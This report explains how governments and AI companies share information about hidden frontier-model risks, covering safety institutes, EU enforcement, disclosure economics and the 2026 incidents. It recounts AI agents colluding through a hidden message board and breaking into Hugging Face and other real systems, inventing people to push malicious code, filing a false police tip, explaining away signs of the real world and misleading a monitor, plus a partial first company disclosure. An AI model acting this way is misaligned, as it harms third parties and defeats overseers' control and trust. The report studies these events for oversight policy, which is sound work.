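# How governments and AI companies share information about hidden model risks

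## Who shares information about AI risks, and what is each side missing?

AI companies and governments share information about the risks of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The companies build these models, and governments must deal with the harm if one goes wrong. They share information through government testing of unreleased models, classified reviews, legally required incident reports, confidential channels and audits by private evaluators. All of these respond to an information asymmetry, in which one party to a decision knows something relevant that the other does not. They are meant to reveal hidden risks, which are hazards of a model that outsiders, and sometimes the developer too, do not know about.

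For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company can run its own models without safeguards (the refusal training and filters that normally stop a model from giving harmful help). But it had no good way to judge whether the answers would be useful, because much of the knowledge needed to do so is secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, had that knowledge but no frontier model of its own.

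According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, deliberately attacking the model to see what it would reveal. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and Anthropic turned it into a filter. The agency had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the filter on invented conversations. Anthropic described this gap between a security agency and a private firm as harder to deal with than the engineering.

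Neither the government nor the AI company knew at the start how much Claude could help someone build a bomb. In cases like this, what people call information sharing is the two sides working together to find out something that neither could have found alone.

### The parties and their powers

Developers hold most of the knowledge about their own models. When the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, it complained that most evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) of the most advanced systems took place inside the big AI companies, and that nobody outside them could verify the results (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

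Governments have set up safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced models. The two most relevant here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) compared the earliest institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan. They found that each had technical staff, a place inside government, a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Britain's institute had far more resources than the American one, with around £100 million and dozens of researchers compared with $10 million and about a dozen staff.

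Intelligence and cyber agencies know what hostile states and criminals are attempting, and which technical details would help them. The British founding paper gave this as the reason only governments can run tests on national security matters. These agencies usually reach companies through an institute. In the US, for instance, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government who give feedback on CAISI's evaluations.

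Unlike the other parties, a regulator can give orders. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Office, which gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, the Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the EU could also restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, called this remark new in connection with actual incidents.

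The last group is private evaluators, including firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, which sell or donate their testing skills. They have no powers of their own, so they see only what a contract, or a law that requires an audit, lets them see.

UK AISI tests models by consent and cannot force any company to hand one over. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days. British law did not change when the institute lost access or when it regained it.

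Still, a company that shares information voluntarily can offer daily contact with its engineers and a frank list of its own weak spots, and it is hard to see how a regulator could order that. Compelling disclosure also takes staff, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

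### Four states of knowledge

The company and the government may both know about a hazard, or only the company may, or only the government, or neither. The right form of cooperation depends on which of these is true, and much confusion in policy debates comes from proposing a solution for one case as if it worked for the others.

Some hazards are already known to both governments and companies. In 2023 the British government wrote that existing safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing AI systems. The companies that signed a set of White House commitments that summer accepted that weaknesses may remain even after thorough red teaming. The two sides have nothing left to disclose to each other here, but they still need to fix the problem, agree on common standards and inform third parties who are exposed to it. Anthropic's plan to share its nuclear filter method with the Frontier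 Model Forum, an industry body, is an example of informing third parties.

Legislators worry most about hazards that only the company knows about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, on their own and outside the test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. European officials did not know about the break-in until OpenAI published that post. Legal reporting duties exist for this situation, as do regulators' requests for documents and audits in which an outsider reads internal records.

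Sometimes the government has information that AI companies lack, as NNSA did with its nuclear indicators until it released them to Anthropic. An agency can pass on a version of what it knows through confidential exchange, or officials can apply their secret knowledge to a model in a classified review without handing that knowledge over. The United States has built such a review for hacking. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the details of voluntary tests were final, days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their own AI tools. The White House had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

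A reporting law doesn't help with hazards nobody has noticed, because a company cannot report what it has not seen. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers found ways past the company's filters that its own staff had missed. One was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching the single flaw. This is the company's own account, but it is more believable because a firm gains little from admitting that outsiders beat its defences. Pre-deployment testing, meaning evaluation before public release, and outside audits with deep access are suited to finding hazards that a company has missed.

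Who knows about a hazard can change within a day. For example, a weakness in a filter is unknown to everyone until a government tester finds it, and the company doesn't know about it until the tester sends an email.

### What the parties can share

The British founding paper blamed the "insight gaps" between industry, government and the public on technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns. It added that in 2023 developers had no clear channel for sharing information with a government. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also kept firms from sharing information freely with each other, so the department suggested that the institute might act as a go-between.

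- Model access. This can mean the finished product or versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Anthropic gave the two institutes the full range, so that testers could first work out attacks on an unprotected model and then try them against stronger and stronger defences.
- Test results, which travel in both directions. A company can hand over its own findings, and an institute can report back what it found.
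- Incident reports: accounts of what went wrong in testing or in use, including near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.
- Safeguard designs. Anthropic supplied the architecture of its defences, its documented vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and the live scores its filters assigned to each attempt. Its reasoning was that testers with this material could aim at likely weak points and stop searching blind. The same material would be a gift to an attacker.
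- Threat intelligence, such as the nuclear indicators. This flows mostly from government to company, although companies see attempts at misuse that no agency does.
- Plans for internal use, meaning how a developer intends to run a model inside its own business before release, or without any release at all.

The early agreements provide the least basis for sharing plans for internal use. The 2023 White House commitments tied both red teaming and published reports to public releases, so they might not cover a powerful model that a company kept for itself. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do damage before any customer has used it.

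### From the 2023 commitments to the renamed institutes

The exchange began in July 2023, when seven companies accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up with the Biden administration. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments. The companies would have insiders and outsiders red-team their models for biological, cyber and other dangers, and would reward people who reported weaknesses. The wording on information sharing was softer, committing the companies only to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

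Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and the text set no penalty for companies that fell short. The White House presented the commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended to follow them until such rules arrived. Eight more firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed up that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

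In November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the EU met the major AI developers at a safety summit hosted by the British government at Bletchley Park. The chair's statement, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), sets out how they agreed to divide responsibility for testing models. Developers remained responsible for testing their own models. Governments took on a growing role in ensuring that external testers also tested them, before and after release, and planned to share the results, where it was safe to, with other countries where a model would be used.

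Britain launched its institute at the summit, building on a taskforce it had started that April. The United States announced its own in the same month as the summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. Under its founding paper, the British institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them, and Araujo and colleagues noted that some analysts already worried that closeness to industry, though it had been productive, might make such bodies less impartial.

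American testing got its formal basis on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute would receive major new models before and after release and, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, give feedback on possible safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Two months later, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

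Both institutes then dropped the word "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. A ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament also allowed that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

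The American change came in June 2025 and was more openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said the renamed CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations, study foreign models for backdoors, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The trade outlet FedScoop judged CAISI's main role largely unchanged. Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics* (2025) instead interprets the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

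FedScoop's account is more accurate on the practice of testing. CAISI continued to test unreleased models by agreement, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Carvao's point holds for the choice of what to test. The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That focus is sensible on a small budget, but it may leave out hidden risks, which nobody has demonstrated yet.

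Five forms of cooperation have come out of this history, and by late 2026 they were running side by side.

| Form | What passes to whom | Can the company refuse? | Suits hazards known to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Model access to a safety institute, findings back to the company | Yes | Neither side |
| Classified review | Model access to officials with secret threat knowledge | Yes, under the US scheme | The government only, or neither side |
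| Legal reporting | Incident reports and documents to a regulator | No, where the law applies | The company only |
| Confidential exchange | Threat intelligence one way, safeguard designs and warnings the other | Usually | One side only |
| Outside audit | Model access and internal records to a private evaluator | Yes, unless a law requires the audit | The company only, or neither side |

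## Why do companies not fully know the hazards of their own models?

AI companies do not fully know the hazards of their own models because a model's behaviour comes from training, not from instructions written line by line. Companies run tests to find out what the training has produced, but the tests miss things. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all disclosed that models they were testing had acted against real organisations without permission. Later investigations produced unusually detailed evidence of what the testers had not known and why.

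### What makes hazards hard to see

A language model learns its abilities in training, where the developer rewards good results and the model picks up whatever methods bring the reward. The developer therefore has no list of written rules to read back, as programmers do with ordinary software. OpenAI, for example, trained its models to work in teams on some tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), copies of a research model then began leaving each other messages on tasks where each was supposed to work alone. The company believes the habit spread from the team training. More serious forms of this messaging, such as sharing data, became more common during one training run, and OpenAI measured the rise only when it reviewed the records after the Hugging Face incident.

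Companies that investigate a fault in a model do not always find its cause. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic (2026) examined why Claude Mythos 5 tended to explain away signs that it was on the real internet and not in a simulation. The company searched its training data and its released models, back to the Claude 4 series, but found no single root cause.

A test can show that a model has an ability, but it can rarely rule one out. Suppose a model's true hacking ability is the best result it could get with any prompt, any set of tools and any amount of computing time. Testers can try only some of these combinations, so they may miss the best one. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be a good deal higher. Testers raise that bound through elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with prompts, tools or further training.

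OpenAI's scores on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, were a poor guide to what its models could do together because the evaluation treated each model as working alone. Before July 2026, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents (models that work through many steps on their own) then began to pool their work, and broke into a real company's servers to look for answers. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from the unsolved 198. OpenAI concluded that the group could do far more than any one agent.

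Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and agents went beyond their instructions in 10 of the runs (*Incident Report*, 2026). If the runs were independent, a tester who tried the challenge five times would have had about a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Anthropic's first search of its own tests found six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rate would be higher counting only runs with a working internet connection, but no tester would expect to find a bad run by reading a sample.

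Dangerous abilities could also go undetected before release because models can tell when they are being tested and can exploit loopholes in evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that both behaviours had become more common.

Anthropic rebuilt one of the summer's incidents as a simulation to check whether its newer models shared the faults of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% may therefore reflect either recklessness or how often a model recognizes a test and plays along. Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. Its researchers also found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit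 possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

A model's abilities keep changing after testing ends. Bengio and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power on each answer. A developer can increase this computing power without retraining the model. The OpenAI agents that caused most of the trouble in July were using very large amounts of it, and some tried riskier strategies the longer they reasoned. Hazards can also appear when a developer gives a model a new task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic released in 2025, sent a false tip to a police website in July 2026 after Anthropic set it to work on randomly chosen web pages.

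Companies cannot interpret their own test results for some hazards, which is why Anthropic needed NNSA's help with its nuclear tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies took these precautions without knowing whether their models were dangerous.

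Release schedules leave little time to study any one model. When Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 in September, it already had two newer models to compare it with. Understanding a single failure takes a long time. Each of the runs in question lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to an initial eight-week investigation of four incidents. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated slowing of frontier development partly because it is difficult to build tests that predict real behaviour.

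### Missing science and missing disclosure

Bengio and colleagues divide the obstacles to managing AI risk into technical and institutional ones. The technical obstacles are gaps in the science. Reliable testing before release has become harder. Abilities are also "jagged", meaning that a model may excel at a difficult task and fail at a simpler one, so testers cannot safely infer one ability from another. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, since abilities grow quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly. Regulating too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies and governments both lack this scientific knowledge, so sharing information openly with each other would not fill the gap.

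A separate problem is that companies know more about their models than outsiders do. Much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyber-attacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of stronger models. But Bengio and colleagues found that most such efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into law. What outsiders learn therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish.

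The events of summer 2026 do not fit neatly under either heading. The companies had detailed records of what their models had done, so the facts were discoverable. But the people who could have told a government about them did not know them either. If Anthropic had given a regulator all its test records in June, the regulator would have received an enormous amount of text with no indication of where to look.

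### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them without the filters on the versions it sells, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. A research model OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

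| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. Such notes grow into an improvised message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team sees both the messages and the internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
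| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage. Staff take the damaged service offline and begin repairs. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A third alert prompts a wider investigation at OpenAI. |
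| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI's staff had three chances to understand the problem before the break-in, and each time someone saw part of it. An internal team watched agents use the message board in May, and the responders in June also knew about the board. But the leaders of the July response either did not know it existed or did not understand what it meant. This was an information asymmetry within the company, though people usually use the term for one between a company and the state.

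The July responders treated the trouble as a software fault. They repaired the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker, and the tests were running again two days after the alert. The repairs did not address the models' tendency to work together and look for answers in places they were forbidden to access. By 8 July, agents had found a new way onto the internet. OpenAI has since accepted that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

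Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security team detected and stopped the intrusion, but when the company announced the attack, it still did not know which language model was behind it (Willison, 2026). Four days later, the two companies compared their findings. The stolen credentials OpenAI had discovered were among those Hugging Face had already replaced, and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

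OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but the account left out the observations in May and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. On 28 July, the company disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident. It made the May observations and the two earlier alerts public five weeks after its first account, so officials who relied on its posts would not have had full information until late August.

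### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search. Staff stopped all hacking tests that day and reviewed transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did, from tests in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

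An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find hidden text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of data in a real company's database. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was online. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

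Anthropic told its testing partner, Irregular, and the three organisations about the break-ins on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. So Anthropic, Irregular and at least two of the victims had been unaware of the break-ins for up to three months.

Anthropic had held the evidence all that time, in files that nobody had read closely. Staff had no reason to look until OpenAI, a rival, disclosed its own problem. They then needed about a day to find the evidence, which suggests that the obstacle was not a lack of science. Anthropic deserves some credit for searching, since a company can have reasons not to, and for urging other developers to do the same. But the search depended on OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI found its own problem partly because the victim had announced an attack.

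The July search was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used AI agents to pick out the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering records for METR. They included a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

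A company can find the transcript of an incident and still not know why its model acted as it did. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew that account in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. It attributed the error to its wish to disclose quickly.

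Several experiments had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of output from the incident, without the history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

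The research model that had stopped on its own also looked less reassuring on a second examination. When researchers reran it from points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome in April or later may have been luck. They found a different fault in Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed without checking that the attack was permitted. It was much less likely to go ahead when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

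Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, but has since added one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that watches tests as they run and blocks a model that tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access. Automated review of transcripts afterwards is less dependable. When Anthropic tested its new monitors for this purpose on the old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

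These findings concern models without their usual protections. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. This is somewhat reassuring for customers, but less so for a government that wants to know what happens inside an AI company, where staff routinely run unprotected models.

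### The British institute's own incident

UK AISI, a government tester, was also taken by surprise. It tests how well models can hack simulated networks, and it asks developers to let it switch off their filters so that it can measure a model's full ability. In July it had also deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools.

In this setting, agents went beyond their instructions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

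The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and within about an hour staff had stopped every run. Before going public, the institute notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to alert the users the agents had contacted. It was also investigating the case with Anthropic and OpenAI. A reader commenting under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) says the institute also brought in CAISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, though a comment is weak evidence. The institute disclosed the incident publicly on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026).

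The institute took three days, compared with Anthropic's three months, because of its general security monitoring. Nobody was watching the test itself. The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because nobody had thought it necessary. Public testers can evidently fall behind a model's abilities, just as the company that built it can.

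It is also unclear whether Anthropic warned the institute about what it had found. Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July and by the 24th had identified a break-in by Mythos 5. On the 25th, the institute was running Mythos 5 with an open connection. Neither organisation mentions a warning during those few days in its post. A warning might not have helped, since the institute had opened the connection deliberately and OpenAI's case was already public. But it would have given the testers specific information about the model they were running, which only Anthropic had at the time.

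### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It described the effects as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

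One of the agencies was the Philadelphia Police Department. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the department's page about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective. Anthropic had been using the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not from sending forms.

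The State Department also received false paperwork. The *New York Times*, as quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), reported that Anthropic's agents had completed visa applications on the department's website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that there were 20 applications, one in May and 19 in August, and that officials had processed none of them when the applications came to light.

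If those dates are right, most of the applications went in after Anthropic had begun searching for break-ins. It was looking for models that had reached the internet when they should not have, or had attacked somebody there. A model that is allowed online but fills in the wrong form fails in a different way, and Anthropic's new filter against break-outs might not catch it. Each time, the company had guarded against the dangers it had already thought of. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded in October by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

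The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 7 October. The table shows the time taken to detect and the time taken to report, for this case and the earlier ones.

| Case | When it happened | Time until the tester discovered it | Time from discovery to telling those affected | What led to the discovery |
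|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 9 days from the first break-in | Same day | A security alert, then a comparison with Hugging Face's findings |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April to July | Up to about three months | 3 days, with one organisation out of reach at first | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | About seven months | Some time before 9 September | Gathering records for METR |
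| UK AISI's test | 25–28 July | Up to 3 days | Within a week, for GitHub | A general security alert |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 72 days | 9 days | Anthropic's own investigation |

Anthropic's nine-day delay in contacting the police is hard to justify, since it had contacted two hacked companies within three days in July. But 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company knew there was something to report. The White House responded to the October cases with a reporting mandate (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened the wait in Philadelphia by nine days at most, and Anthropic would have had to read its own records sooner to shorten the other 72 days.

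## When does a company gain from testing, telling or staying silent?

Anthropic held the records of its models' break-ins for months before anyone read them closely. Searching for hazards and admitting to them both cost money, so a company has to decide how hard to look and how much to tell. It gains from telling when outsiders can check the claim and would otherwise assume the worst. It gains from silence when outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad result or has no result. Testing is worthwhile if the losses the company expects to avoid exceed the cost of the test plus any losses from disclosing what it finds. Economists have studied these conditions since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer products.

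### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the basic argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have got a better price by saying "at least seven". If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. So any seller with apples in the box does best by stating the true number.

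Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 (dangerous) to 100 (safe), and each company knows its own. If they all stay silent, outsiders assume each has the average score, 50. Companies above 50 then gain by publishing their scores, which lowers the average of the silent ones to 25. Now those above 25 gain by publishing too, and so on until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

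Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a "persuasion game", in which a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which facts to show a buyer or a regulator. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that is to show everything. Grossman concluded that if disclosure costs nothing, no law needs to require it, but he urged extreme caution about this policy conclusion.

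Such caution is justified for AI, because the argument depends on outsiders being able to verify what a company says. A claim that a model cannot help a novice build a weapon is much harder to verify than a count of apples, since a low test score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Grossman's answer for products whose quality is hard to verify was a warranty. A seller who cannot prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down. An AI company could promise to pay for any harm its model does, but in a catastrophe the promise would be worth no more than the company's assets.

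Outsiders also have to know what to ask. Grossman admitted in a footnote that disclosure laws seem useful when a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Nobody outside OpenAI, for example, would have thought to ask whether its agents had built a message board. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) modelled a single seller in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* and found that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of consumers unaware of a possible hazard grows.

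Finally, the company has to lose something by staying silent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares AI systems to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge for themselves. If customers cannot tell how risky a system is, they will not pay less for a risky one, so its maker loses little by saying nothing.

### How bad news hides behind ignorance

In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts even when publishing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, set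 out the equation that follows from this assumption, which is easy to apply to the safety scores above.

Let q be the share of companies that have tested their models and know their scores. The rest don't know their scores, which average 50, so they have nothing to disclose. Let t be the score that outsiders assign to a silent company. A company that knows its score will publish it if it is above t and hide it if it is below.

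The silent group therefore contains two kinds of company. The untested ones make up a share 1 − q of all companies and average 50. Those hiding a bad score make up a share q·t/100 and average t/2. If outsiders judge correctly, t is the average of the whole silent group:

t = [50(1 − q) + (q·t/100)·(t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q·t/100]

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

q·t²/200 + (1 − q)·t − 50(1 − q) = 0

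When half the companies have tested, t is about 41. When 90% have tested, it is about 24.

| Share of companies that have tested (q) | Silence threshold (t) | Companies hiding a bad score, as a share of all companies | Chance that a silent company is hiding a bad score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 9% | 90% |

Hiding gets harder as outsiders learn that more companies have tested. When the share of companies that have tested (q) rises from 50% to 90%, the share of tested companies that hide their scores falls from 41% to 24%. But hiders remain just over a fifth of all companies, because more companies now have a score to hide. That fraction falls substantially only when nearly every company has tested. The companies that still hide when 90% have tested are also more dangerous on average, with a mean score of 12, compared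 with 21 when half have tested. More testing would therefore make silence a much better warning sign, but it would not by itself get the worst results disclosed.

This hurts companies that really have not tested. Their average score is 50, but outsiders treat them as if it were 41 or 24. They would benefit from being able to prove that they have not tested.

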